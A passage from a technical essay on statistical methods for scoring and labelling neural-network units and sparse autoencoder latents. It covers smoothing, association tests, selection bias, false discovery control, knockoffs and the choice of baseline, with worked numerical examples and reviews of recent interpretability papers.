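while that of concealment barely moves, from 370 to 372. The surname still comes first by a factor of more than nine, and its score now depends mainly on the number the analyst chose. Adding 0.1 gives it an odds ratio of about 15,700, and adding 1 gives about 2,020. Concealment stays between 370 and 374 in both cases.

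Monroe and colleagues found the same problem in the words that Democrats and Republicans used in US Senate speeches on abortion in 1999 and 2000. Before any correction, the words ranked as most partisan were those that only one party had used. After they added a little to every count, obscure words such as "Chinese" and "bankruptcy" still dominated the list. Some of these words were connected to the debate, since one senator had proposed an amendment to stop protesters at abortion clinics from using bankruptcy to escape fines, but they were still implausible as the words that best distinguished the parties.

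Adding a constant to the frequencies has a different effect. When *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* compared firing rates on reasoning text and other text, it added 0.01 to each. A latent that fires on less than 1 per cent of the reasoning text then has a ratio below

(0.01 + 0.01) / (0 + 0.01) = 2

even if the latent never fires on anything else. A latent with rates of 0.5 per cent and 0.01 per cent has a true ratio of 50 and a smoothed ratio of 1.5. One with rates of 50 and 10 per cent has a true ratio of 5 and a smoothed ratio of 4.6, so it ranks higher. The smoothing thus hides latents that fire rarely and selectively.

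More data would not help, because the 0.01 added to each rate stays the same however large the dataset is, while 0.5 added to a count matters less as the dataset grows. The constant also has the least effect where there is the least data. In the running example, it is equivalent to about 1,000 extra firings on the 99,950 passages without concealment, half a firing on the 50 with it, and 0.03 of a firing on the three with the surname. After smoothing, the likelihood ratio is 84 for the surname and 35 for concealment, so the concept with only three occurrences still ranks first.

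### Informative priors

Adding the same number to every cell does not use what the analyst already knows, such as how often the unit fires overall. With an informative prior, the analyst instead adds imaginary passages that contain the concept and assumes the unit fires on them at its overall rate of 0.2 per cent. This pulls the enrichment ratio strongly towards 1 when the concept has few real occurrences, but hardly changes it when there are many.

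| Imaginary passages added | A: conceals information | B: asks a question | D: rare surname |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 200 | 4.0 | 500 |
| 1 | 196 | 4.0 | 375 |
| 10 | 167 | 4.0 | 116 |
| 100 | 67 | 4.0 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

Concealment ranks above the surname once the prior is equivalent to more than about five passages. But a prior equivalent to 1,000 passages also removes most of the enrichment of concealment, which is based on 20 real co-occurrences. The analyst cannot determine which row to use from the data in the table, but can estimate the size of the prior from many other concepts, assuming that the new one resembles them.

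Monroe and colleagues based their informative prior on how often senators used each word across all topics, and gave it the weight of 500 words per party per day, about the average amount of speech on a topic. They ranked words by the log odds ratio divided by its standard error. Without the informative prior, this ranking showed Republicans speaking about babies and the details of the procedure, and Democrats about women and their right to choose, but common words such as "the" and "not" ranked too high. With the prior, words such as "infant", "brutal" and "alive" replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" in the Republican top 20.

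The same prior had almost no effect on topics with far more speech, such as defence after the invasion of Iraq, and overwhelmed the data on topics with very little. It also left every word with some score, so there was no natural place to cut the list.

Monroe and colleagues tried a Laplace prior, which sets most differences to exactly zero unless the data strongly contradict it. They tested it on speeches congratulating home-state sports teams, where they expected no partisan difference, and only a handful of words kept nonzero scores, all very small. The method requires more computation, and the analyst must still choose how strict the prior is.

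### Tests of association

Dunning's remedy was to replace the score with the statistic from a likelihood-ratio test. The test compares the probability of the data if the unit fires at one rate on all passages with the probability if it has separate rates for passages with and without the concept. The statistic, usually written G², is twice the logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities. If the unit and the concept are independent and the counts are large enough, G² exceeds 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time.

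Unlike enrichment, G² increases with the number of occurrences even when the unit detects all of them. It is 37 for the surname, and would be about 365 if the surname had occurred 29 times. In the Swiss bank text, ranking by G² put "the Swiss", "can be", "previous year" and "mineral water" at the top of the list in place of pairs seen once. Of the 2,693 pairs Dunning analysed, only 11 met the conditions for the ordinary chi-squared test, and all 11 contained the word "the".

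Moore shows that G² is 2*N* times the plug-in mutual information, measured in natural logarithms. It therefore ranks concepts in the same order as information gain, with questions first at 334, concealment at 183 and the surname last. If the probabilities stay the same, doubling the size of the corpus doubles every G². A high value can come from a strong association, a common concept or a large corpus, so the analyst cannot compare values from corpora of different sizes without dividing by *N*.

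G² is also only approximate for small counts. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by calculating the probability of the observed overlap, or a larger one, directly from the totals. For the surname, the probability that all three occurrences fall among the 200 firings by chance is

(200 × 199 × 198) / (100,000 × 99,999 × 99,998) ≈ 0.000000008

or about 8 in a billion. The approximation based on G² gives about 1 in a billion. The test was once practical only for small samples, but Moore describes shortcuts that let an ordinary computer handle samples of up to 100 billion.

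Three occurrences can therefore be strong evidence that some association exists for a single concept chosen in advance. The size of that association remains very uncertain, and the exact test does not measure it. An analyst who found the surname by searching through many concepts would also have to correct for the number searched.

The exact test still assumes that the observations are independent. If the three passages come from one document about a lawsuit and the unit responds to them all in the same way, they amount to one observation, and the probability of the coincidence rises from 8 in a billion to about 1 in 500. Dunning makes the same assumption for words in running text. He accepts that neighbouring words are not independent and that a word's frequency changes with the topic, but considers the assumption good enough in practice. It is not good enough for a name that occurs in only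 one article.

### Ranking by the lower end of an interval

To keep the size of the association in view while allowing for uncertainty, an analyst can calculate a confidence interval and rank concepts by its lower end. The variance of the log odds ratio is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of the four cells. With 0.5 added to each cell, the standard error for the surname, in natural logarithms, is

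√(1/3.5 + 1/197.5 + 1/0.5 + 1/99,800.5) ≈ 1.51

and the 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side.

| | Odds ratio with 0.5 added | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: conceals information | 372 | 208 to 663 |
| B: asks a question | 16 | 11 to 23 |
| D: rare surname | 3,537 | 182 to 69,000 |

By the point estimates, the surname leads concealment by a wide margin. By the lower ends, concealment leads with 208 against 182.

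That reversal depends on how the intervals are calculated. Most of the surname's standard error comes from the empty cell, which contains only the 0.5 the analyst added. If the analyst adds 1 to each cell instead, the lower ends are 224 for the surname and 211 for concealment, so the surname is ahead again. It is also ahead if the analyst uses an exact interval for the share of occurrences on which the unit fires and treats the unit's overall firing rate as known. The lower ends for the enrichment ratio are then 146 for the surname and 132 for concealment. The data do not establish which of the two has the stronger association. The intervals show this better than either ranking, because the surname's upper end is nearly 400 times its lower end, while concealment's is about three times its lower end.

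Ranking by the lower end of the interval favours, by design, concepts with plenty of data. A unit that perfectly detects something very rare will rank below a less selective unit whose concept is common, so an analyst looking for the rare concept may miss it. The interval also does not account for clustering. If the 50 passages with concealment carry only as much information as 17 independent ones, the interval for concealment should be considerably wider.

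Recent work often combines several remedies but still ranks by the point estimate. In *Generative Modeling of Intrinsically Disordered Protein Regions by Reinforcing Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Liu, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) look for SAE latents that fire more on proteins with a given function or location than on others. They add 0.5 to all four cells of the contingency table and use a hypergeometric test, which is based on the same distribution as Fisher's exact test. They keep latents that pass the test, fire on at least 5 per cent of the chosen proteins, and have odds of firing at least twice as high on those proteins as on the others. They then rank the remaining latents by log odds ratio.

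One of their sets contains only 101 sequences, from the nuclear pore complex, and is compared with 100,000 others. A latent that fires on 6 of the 101 and none of the others would pass the 5 per cent rule with an odds ratio of about 13,600. One that fires on 60 of the 101 and 1,000 of the others would rank far lower, with an odds ratio of about 144, though it covers ten times as many of the sequences of interest. Many of the top latents did match sequence patterns that biologists already associate with the functions, so the filters evidently removed much of the noise, but a latent's rank in the list is less reliable than its presence there.

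### Why additive error bounds do not help with rare concepts

Some studies guarantee mathematically that their estimates lie within a fixed distance of the true value. The effect on a ratio depends on how large that distance is relative to the frequency. An error of 0.001 is negligible for questions, which have a frequency of 0.2. But concealment has an estimated frequency of 0.0005, so with the same error the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.0015. Even if the share of firings with concealment were known to be exactly 10 per cent, the enrichment ratio could be anything from 67 upwards.

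Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, compare 10,000 natural images with images that a generator produced from the same captions. An SAE with 32,000 latents supplies the concepts, and the score for each is

δ = σ(mean activation in generated images − mean activation in natural images)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 means no difference. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9.

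The paper proves a bound on the error of the estimated score and concludes that 10,000 images are enough for accurate measurement. The exponent in the printed bound is twice what the sum in the proof supports. With the correct exponent, and activations between 0 and 10, the estimate lies within 0.05 of the true score with 95 per cent probability, rather than within 0.034 as the printed bound implies.

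An error of 0.05 is much smaller than the gap between 0.5 and 0.1, so the bound can support a finding of suppression when the estimated score is very low. It is of little use when a rare concept scores close to 0.5. Suppose a concept appears in one natural image in 2,000, always with an activation of 10. If the generator never produces it, the difference in mean activation is −0.005 and the score is 0.499. If the generator produces it three times as often as it appears in natural images, the score is 0.502. Both scores are well within 0.05 of 0.5, so the bound cannot distinguish either generator from one that produces the concept at the natural rate.

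Bohacek and colleagues also convert the score into what they call an odds ratio, the exponential of the difference in mean activation. This value is 0.995 for the concept that the generator never produces, even though the ratio of the concept's frequency in generated images to its frequency in natural images is zero.

A sample of 10,000 images may be too small to capture rare concepts. A concept found in one image in 2,000 would appear about five times. To estimate its frequency to within 10 per cent of its true value, with 95 per cent confidence, an analyst would need about 384 independent occurrences, or roughly 770,000 images.

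## Errors from searching many concepts

An analyst who labels a unit with the highest-scoring concept from a long list will usually overestimate how strongly the two are associated. Every score contains some sampling error, and the top concept is likely to be one whose error raised its score. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse. It arises even if each score is correct on average, and equally when the analyst searches many units for one concept.

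### Ten thousand unrelated concepts

A concept that is as rare as concealment but unrelated to the unit has an expected overlap of only 0.1 passages, so a single overlap gives it an enrichment of 10. With 50 occurrences, and a unit that fires on 0.2 per cent of passages, the probability of at least one overlap is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.095

If the analyst tests 10,000 such concepts, about 950 will score at least 10, and about 46 will overlap at least twice and score at least 20. The highest score will be 30 in nearly three out of four searches.

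In a fresh sample of 100,000 passages, the average enrichment of the 950 leading concepts would be 1, the correct value, and about 860 of them would have an enrichment of zero.

Selection also inflates estimates of real associations, as a minimum support count does. A concept of the same frequency with a true enrichment of 10 has an average estimated enrichment of 33 in the datasets where it overlaps with the unit at least three times.

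The 20 overlaps between the unit and concealment have a probability of less than one in 10³⁸ by chance, so a search of this size could not explain them. The surname match could more easily be due to chance. If an analyst tests one unit against 10,000 concepts as rare as the surname, the probability of finding an equally good match by chance is less than one in 10,000. But an analyst with an SAE of 65,536 latents may search all of them as well. If each latent fires on 200 passages, about five of the 655 million latent-concept pairs would match as perfectly as the surname does by chance. And if the surname's three passages come from one document and amount to a single observation, about 20 of the 10,000 concepts would match this one unit by chance.

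### Why rare concepts fill the top of the list

The table gives the typical highest enrichment among 10,000 unrelated concepts of the same frequency, for a unit that fires on 200 passages.

| Passages with the concept | Expected overlap | Typical highest enrichment |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20,000 | 40 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 500 |

The overlap varies by chance by about the square root of its expected value. For a concept as common as questions, that is about 6 passages when 40 are expected, which barely changes the ratio. For a concept that appears in only one passage, a single overlap raises the ratio to its maximum of 500. About 20 of the 10,000 single-passage concepts would tie at that ratio by chance.

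When a list mixes common and rare concepts, the top therefore consists mostly of rare concepts that happened to overlap once or twice. The concept Questions, with a real enrichment of 4, would rank below hundreds of them. Smoothing, or ranking by the lower end of an interval, moves many of these rare concepts down the list, but an interval calculated for one concept isn't adjusted for how many others the analyst tried.

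### Selecting on one part of the data, scoring on another

The most direct remedy is to select concepts using one part of the data and calculate their reported scores on another. The errors that led to a concept's selection do not affect its score on the second part, so that score is as reliable as one for a concept chosen in advance.

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* builds its vocabulary around this kind of separation.

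The 2026 paper applying SAEs to a model of particle-physics data calls a latent a "candidate" if it was identified through an association, and "validated" if it has also survived further tests and matched controls. To measure how many latents a concept needs, the paper selects them on a discovery split, then refits and scores on held-out events.

A concept's overlap with the unit in a second sample is weaker evidence of relevance than it may seem. Suppose the analyst splits the 100,000 passages into halves, and in each half every unrelated concept occurs 25 times and the unit fires 100 times. About 490 of the 10,000 concepts will overlap with the unit in the first half, and about 24 of those will overlap again in the second, each with an enrichment of at least 20. The average second-half enrichment of all 490 will be close to 1. But if the analyst reports only the 24 that overlapped in both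 halves, the selection bias returns.

Splitting also assumes the two parts are independent, so all the passages from one document must go into the same part. And it leaves less data for each step. A random split into halves puts all three passages with the surname in the same half one time in four. The analyst then either never notices the surname or cannot test it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* lost nearly a third of its selected latents for this reason.

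*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reruns the search for a neuron's concept on bootstrap samples, which are datasets drawn with replacement from the original, and reports the set of concepts that win most often instead of a single winner. If the right concept is among the candidates and some further assumptions hold, the method bounds the probability that the set contains it. This is useful when several concepts fit about equally well. But resampling does not replace a data split, because a passage that produced a chance overlap appears in about 63 per cent of bootstrap samples, so an accident in the original data can look stable.

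### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates how high the scores would go if there were nothing to find. The simplest form compares two groups. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) pools 26 values, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of 13, and recalculates the difference between the groups each time. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference. It is calculated as the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

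For a search over concepts, the analyst can adapt the test as follows:

1. Reassign the unit's 200 firings to passages at random, leaving the concept labels in place.
2. Recalculate the scores of all 10,000 concepts and record the highest.
3. Repeat this, say, 999 times.
4. Compare each real score with the 1,000 highest scores, counting the one from the real data.

A concept is significant at the 5 per cent level, even after a search of many concepts, if its score beats 95 per cent of the highest scores from repeated shuffles of the data. Each shuffle keeps a passage's concept labels together, so the test allows for concepts that tend to occur in the same passages.

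If 1,000 of the 10,000 concepts each occur in only one passage, and no two share a passage, at least one of them will reach the maximum enrichment ratio of 500 in about 86 per cent of shuffles. Neither concealment nor the surname could then pass, however strong the evidence. The analyst can avoid this by scoring the shuffles with p-values from Fisher's exact test instead of enrichment ratios. A single-passage concept that matches has a p-value of 0.002, while the surname's is 8 in a billion, so chance matches among rare concepts no longer set the threshold for all the others.

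Shuffling passages assumes that they are interchangeable. This assumption fails if passages from the same document resemble each other, because shuffling scatters firings that come in clusters and makes large overlaps look less likely than they are. Shuffling whole documents instead reduces the problem.

### Controlling the share of false discoveries

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses SAE latents to find concepts that differ between groups of texts, such as the answers of people who did and did not receive some information in an experiment. In his example, the information affects 100 of 10,000 concepts. Even if testing each concept at the usual 5 per cent level found all 100, it would also flag about 495 of the 9,900 unaffected ones, so about 83 per cent of the discoveries would be false.

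The oldest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, use it to look for features that respond to motion. They show each model 3,000 synthetic videos of a moving ball, arranged so that any feature depending only on the ball's position has zero expected covariance with the ball's motion. For an SAE with 6,144 latents, the test flags a latent only if its p-value is below 0.05 / 6,144, or about 0.000008. It flagged 109 latents in one video model and none in DINOv2, an image model that processes each frame separately and so cannot represent motion.

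Despite its name, the test can produce false positives, because the sample covariance can be large by chance. Li and colleagues also tested five aspects of motion but corrected only for the number of features, so the expected number of false flags per SAE could be as high as 0.25. The clean result on DINOv2 suggests this did little harm.

Bonferroni's correction guards against even one false discovery, which is often stricter than an exploratory search needs. In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate instead, meaning the expected share of false results among those selected. For *m* tests and a target rate *q*, their procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

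*k*-th smallest p-value ≤ *kq* / *m*

It then selects the first *k* concepts. With 10,000 concepts and a target of 10 per cent, a concept selected alone needs a p-value of at most 0.00001. If it is one of 100 selected, 0.001 is enough. For a concept in 50 passages, the first threshold requires four overlaps with the unit and the second requires three. In Carlson's example, a procedure that still found all 100 real effects would select about 11 false ones with them, rather than 495.

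The guarantee requires valid p-values that are either independent or positively dependent in a particular way. Carlson doubts that SAE latents meet this condition, because their statistics may depend on one another in complicated ways. A version by Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli allows any dependence, but for 10,000 tests it makes every threshold about ten times stricter.

He instead limits the probability of making *k* or more false discoveries, for a small *k* chosen in advance. The method simulates the test statistics by multiplying each text's deviations from the average by a random number. Using the same number for all concepts in a text preserves the dependence between concepts. A concept passes if its real statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of the *k*-th largest simulated one, and further rounds test the remaining concepts again. The proof relies on large samples, so he suggests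 checking the method on placebo groups assigned at random, where any concept it finds is a false discovery. Finding many more than *k* would mean that *k* is too large for the data.

Researchers can combine false-discovery control with data splitting. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) use 7,063 prompts to select latents with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure and 1,755 other prompts to estimate their effects. Liu and colleagues use a strict false discovery rate of 0.001 when searching 16,384 latents for protein functions.

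The false discovery rate applies to the list as a whole. If an analyst selects 100 concepts at a rate of 10 per cent and then picks out the five that sound most alarming, all five could be false without violating the guarantee.

### Knockoffs for SAE latents

Model-X knockoffs, which Emmanuel Candès and colleagues introduced in 2018, control the false discovery rate without calculating p-values. The method gives every real variable an artificial copy that has the same relations to the other variables but no information of its own about the outcome. It selects a real variable only if that variable scores higher than its copy on a measure of relevance to the outcome.

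Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used this to find latents in Pythia-70M, a small language model, that are associated with whether a film review is positive or negative. Of the SAE's 32,768 latents, he kept the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences, because the method needs a reliable estimate of how the latents vary together.

If **X** is the table of centred activations, with one row per sentence and one column per latent, the copies are

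**X̃** = **X**(I − Σ⁻¹S) + **U**Lᵀ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the latents, and S is a diagonal matrix that determines how far each copy may differ from its original. L is a matrix that satisfies LLᵀ = 2S − SΣ⁻¹S, and **U** is a table of independent random numbers from a normal distribution. The formula does not use the sentiment labels, so a copy can predict sentiment only through its resemblance to the real latents.

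Enkhbayar then fitted one logistic regression to all 1,024 originals and copies, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. The statistic for latent *j* is

*W*ⱼ = |coefficient of the original| − |coefficient of the copy|

If a latent adds nothing to the others, its original and its copy are interchangeable, and *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents at or below −*t* therefore gives an estimate of how many useless ones lie at or above *t*. The method uses the smallest *t* for which

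(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

At a target rate of 10 per cent, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 latents passed it. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had a *W* of −0.158 or lower.

The guarantee assumes that the copies reproduce the full distribution of the latents. The construction above does this only for normally distributed variables, whereas SAE latents are exactly zero on many inputs. A copy without those zeros is not interchangeable with its original, so the 10 per cent figure is an approximation of unknown accuracy. Nearly identical latents also force S towards zero, which makes the copies almost the same as the originals and leaves little difference for the comparison to detect.

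Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and the rest do not, but the second claim does not follow from his results. Knockoffs test whether a latent adds information to all the others, so two exact duplicates would both count as useless, as they do in prediction difference analysis. An informative latent can also fail the test because the sample is too small. He also describes latents with strongly negative statistics as misleading, but useless latents should produce some negative values by chance, and the method uses those values to set the threshold.

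Choosing the 512 most active latents does not bias the test, because the choice does not depend on the labels. But it excludes many latents that fire rarely. A latent that fires on one passage in 500, like the one in the running example, would probably be left out.

### Testing importance by betting

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test whether a classifier's output depends on a concept by betting against the null hypothesis that the output *Ŷ* is independent of *Z*ⱼ, the amount of concept *j*. For images, *Z*ⱼ measures how well the image's representation matches that of the concept's name.

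A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it on each round:

*K*ₜ = *K*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + *v*ₜκₜ)

*K*ₜ is the wealth after round *t*, *v*ₜ is the fraction staked, and κₜ is the payoff. Both *v*ₜ and κₜ lie between −1 and 1. In each round, the test takes two images and swaps their concept values. It then uses a function fitted to earlier rounds to compare the real pairs of output and concept with the swapped pairs. The payoff is positive if the real pairs look more like a genuine association. If the output and the concept are independent, swapping makes no systematic difference, so the average payoff is zero and no betting strategy can expect to gain.

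The test rejects the null hypothesis when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5 per cent level. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of ever reaching that level is at most 5 per cent, so the analyst can check after every round and stop as soon as wealth reaches it. If each bet staked half the wealth and gained 0.2 per unit staked, wealth would grow by 10 per cent a round and pass 20 after 32 rounds. The proof assumes that the images are independent draws from one source.

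Testing *m* concepts raises the thresholds. The first concept selected needs a wealth of *m*/α, the second *m*/(2α), and so on. At α = 0.05 with 20 concepts, the thresholds are 400 for the first and 200 for the second, falling to 20 for the last. With 10,000 concepts, the first would need 200,000. This procedure controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the concepts.

Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how quickly they reach the threshold. They tested this on photographs of animals with eight models that link images with text. For each of ten species, they ranked 20 attributes, half of which the species has. On average, the species had 65 per cent of the ten highest-ranked attributes, compared with 53 per cent for a method that fits a simpler linear model to the concepts and 50 per cent expected by chance. The result is modest, but this measure may understate how well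 the test works, because a model can also use an absent attribute as evidence against a species.

### What a significant result leaves open

An association can survive these corrections and still be small. Suppose a neuron counts as firing on its top 5 per cent of passages, and 22 per cent of those contain a question, compared with 20 per cent of all passages. In a corpus of a million passages, that difference is more than 11 standard errors and would survive correction for any realistic number of concepts. But the enrichment ratio is only 1.1, and "asks a question" would be a useless name for the neuron. The speed at which a betting test rejects is only a rough guide to importance, and Teneggi and Sulam describe guarantees about rejection times as an open question.

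A concept may also test as significant because it correlates with the right one. Teneggi and Sulam built images in which the number of blue zeros affects the number of green fives, which in turn affects the number of red threes. Blue zeros are therefore associated with red threes, but add no information about them once the number of green fives is known. A stricter version of their test checks whether the output depends on a concept when all the other listed concepts are held fixed. On a network trained to count the digits, and with a suitable measure of difference, this version found blue zeros relevant no more often than the permitted 5 per cent of the time. With only 100 images, however, it ranked blue twos, which are unrelated to red threes, above green fives.

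Such a test can exclude a correlate only if the analyst has listed the concept that explains it. Li and colleagues state a similar limit for their video test, because a feature that covaries with acceleration may encode some other aspect of motion. Guo and colleagues prove that such associations do not in general determine how altering the latent would change the output.

When the search is over latents, the statistical guarantee does not cover their descriptions. In Carlson's method, the test selects numbered latents, and a language model then describes each one from example texts. A latent can differ reliably between two groups even if its description is wrong, so Carlson checks the descriptions separately on held-out texts.

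## The choice of baseline distribution

Every relevance score compares an observed probability with an expected one, which comes from the baseline distribution. The score can therefore change when the analyst uses different comparison passages, even after every correction for chance. More data makes both probability estimates more precise but does not show whether the baseline suits the question.

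### Where the expectation comes from

The baseline for the enrichment ratio and PMI is the concept's frequency in the whole probe dataset, where 0.05 per cent of passages involve concealing information. The likelihood ratio instead uses the unit's firing rate on a contrast set, the passages without the concept, where it fires 0.18 per cent of the time.

Other methods take the baseline from a model or from other units. MILAN, the neuron-labelling method of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, bases it on how people described neurons in networks trained on everyday objects and scenes. In a network trained on X-rays, "ribs" might suit half the neurons, but MILAN's baseline would still treat it as rare and therefore informative.

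CLIP-Dissect, by Oikarinen and Weng, computes the baseline by averaging over the neurons in the layer under study, so a neuron's score depends on the other neurons in that layer. If "dog" fits one neuron in a layer of 1,000 and hardly fits the others, it scores about 10 bits for that neuron with the full PMI correction. If it fits 100 of the neurons equally well, it scores 3.3 bits for each of them, even though the first neuron responds to the same images in both cases.

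A baseline can also be assumed. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (Kamp, Bakker and Blok, 2025) studied methods that identify the word that mattered most to a text classifier. Kamp and colleagues trained classifiers on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so that no position carried signal, and used a uniform distribution over the 20 positions as the baseline. With one classifier, a simple gradient method picked the start of the text far more often than expected under this baseline. The uniform baseline is fair only because the texts are random, and Kamp and colleagues replaced it when they moved to real sentences.

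Prediction difference analysis and related methods compute their expectation by simulating the removal of a feature. This requires choosing what to put in its place, and researchers have long disagreed about that choice.

### When the concept becomes more common

Suppose an analyst builds a second probe dataset of 100,000 passages from tests designed to provoke concealment, and 10 per cent of its passages conceal information instead of 0.05 per cent. The unit behaves as before. It fires on 40 per cent of the passages with concealment, which is now 4,000 passages, and on 0.18 per cent of the rest, which is about 162. The scores become

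enrichment = 0.4 / 0.0416 ≈ 9.6, so PMI = log₂ 9.6 ≈ 3.3 bits

likelihood ratio = 0.4 / 0.0018 ≈ 222

PMI has fallen from 7.6 to 3.3 bits, while the likelihood ratio has not changed. The fall in PMI is misleading for anyone who wants to name the unit, because the name "concealment" is now right for 96 per cent of the unit's firings, up from 10 per cent. PMI fell because the concept is now more common, which lowers the maximum possible score. No unit can score more than 3.32 bits on a concept found in a tenth of passages, and this one is close to that limit.

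Information gain, by contrast, rises about a hundredfold, from 0.0013 bits to 0.135 bits. Someone comparing the two datasets would conclude that the unit had become less relevant to concealment if they used PMI, and more relevant if they used information gain.

### When the comparison passages become harder

In most corpora, the passages without concealment are recipes, football reports and other text that nobody would confuse with it. An analyst can replace them with near misses, such as a story about a surprise party, an article on trade secrets, or a conversation in which an assistant openly declines to share a password. Suppose the unit fires on 20 per cent of these. The likelihood ratio is then

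0.4 / 0.2 = 2

The table compares the original dataset with each of the two changes, made separately.

| | Original | Concealment at 10% | Near misses as negatives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Firing rate when concept is present | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of firings with the concept | 10% | 96% | 0.1% |
| PMI (bits) | 7.6 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Likelihood ratio | 222 | 222 | 2 |
| Odds ratio | 370 | 370 | 2.7 |
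| Information gain (bits) | 0.0013 | 0.135 | 0.0001 |

The likelihood ratio and the odds ratio don't depend on how common the concept is, but they do depend on what the negatives contain. PMI and information gain depend on both. Only the firing rate in the first row depends on neither, but it involves no comparison with the negatives, so a unit that fired on every passage would score 100 per cent.

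The same unit can have a ratio of 222 against ordinary text and 2 against near misses. In the original table, it fires on 180 passages without concealment. If all 180 are near misses, the corpus contains about 900 near misses, less than 1 per cent of its negatives, and the ratio reaches 222 because the unit never fires on the other 99 per cent. If near misses made up a tenth of the negatives, the ratio would be 20. A high ratio against ordinary text therefore does not show whether the unit detects concealment specifically or responds to anything to do with secrets.

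### "Reasoning" latents and their contrast set

This problem arises when researchers look for latents that represent reasoning. A common method is to run a model on worked solutions and on ordinary text, then select the latents that are more active on the solutions. But words such as "wait" and "let" also appear more often in worked solutions, so a latent that detects one of these words will be selected too.

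*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by George Ma and colleagues, measured how often this happens across 22 configurations of models, layers and datasets. The reasoning text came from either hard mathematics problems with detailed solutions or general questions with written-out reasoning, and the contrast set was ordinary text from the Pile. In each configuration, Ma and colleagues ranked latents by the difference in average activation between reasoning and ordinary text, measured in standard deviations, and kept the top 100.

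They then inserted a few of the tokens most strongly associated with each latent into ordinary text, typically three in a passage of 64 tokens. In the 14 main configurations, this raised the activation of 45 to 90 per cent of the latents, counting every latent whose average rose significantly and by at least 0.2 standard deviations under the most effective insertion method. That threshold is low, and raising it to 0.8 standard deviations reduces the range to 23 to 66 per cent. The effect was weaker in two older Gemma 2 models, where 43 to 56 per cent of latents responded, mostly by small amounts.

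In one layer of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, inserting a few tokens into ordinary text raised average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. The insertion therefore reproduced most of the difference for the most active latents, but much less of it for a typical one.

A second test covered latents that the inserted tokens did not activate. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, proposed what each latent detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that strongly activated the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning text that kept the meaning but barely activated it. Of the 248 latents tested in the main configurations, none met the criteria for a genuine reasoning latent. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

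The criteria are strict, and a model given up to ten rounds to search for counterexamples could probably make a useful but imperfect detector fail. The test also does not measure how often such counterexamples occur in ordinary text. Ma and colleagues limit their claim accordingly and do not rule out latents that respond to both a verbal cue and the reasoning itself, or reasoning spread across many latents. In a small trial, they amplified three of the top latents, and scores on two hard benchmarks stayed the same or fell, but they do not consider such a trial a reliable test of what a latent represents.

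The choice of ranking score made little difference. On one layer of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, inserted tokens activated 96 of the top 100 latents ranked by the smoothed frequency ratio, 95 of the top 100 ranked by how well they separated the two kinds of text, and 90 of the top 100 ranked by the standardised difference. All three scores used the same contrast set, so changing the formula could not remove the problem.

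Changing the reasoning text greatly changed which latents ranked highest. In six configurations, the top-100 lists from the mathematics problems and the general questions had 11 to 32 latents in common. If both lists had mainly captured one general capacity for reasoning, they should have overlapped more.

A mathematical model in the paper suggests why SAEs may favour verbal cues. It represents the activation on a reasoning passage as

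*h* = *a* *v*₁ + *b* *g*

where *v*₁ is a fixed direction for a recurring cue such as "wait", and *g* is the rest of the reasoning, which varies from passage to passage over *k* − 1 other directions. The sparsity penalty λ subtracts λ/2 from the strength of every direction and sets anything smaller to zero. The cue is concentrated in one direction and loses little. The rest is spread thinly over many directions, and most of its components disappear. If *a* and *b* are both 1, λ is 0.5 and the variable part has 100 directions, the code keeps three-quarters of the cue's strength but at most 1.4 per cent of the energy (the squared strength) of everything else. The model assumes perfect directions and leaves out how an SAE learns them, so it offers a possible mechanism and cannot establish that real SAEs work this way.

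An analyst can reduce the problem by building the contrast set from near misses. For reasoning, these could be ordinary passages with the cue words inserted. A latent that only detects "wait" would then fire on both the reasoning text and the contrast set, so it would rank lower before anyone labeled it.

### When the whole probe dataset changes

Switching datasets usually changes both the concept's frequency and the negatives, and it can also change which concepts are available. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration using a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained the network once with ADE20k (19,733 labelled images) and once with Pascal (10,103).

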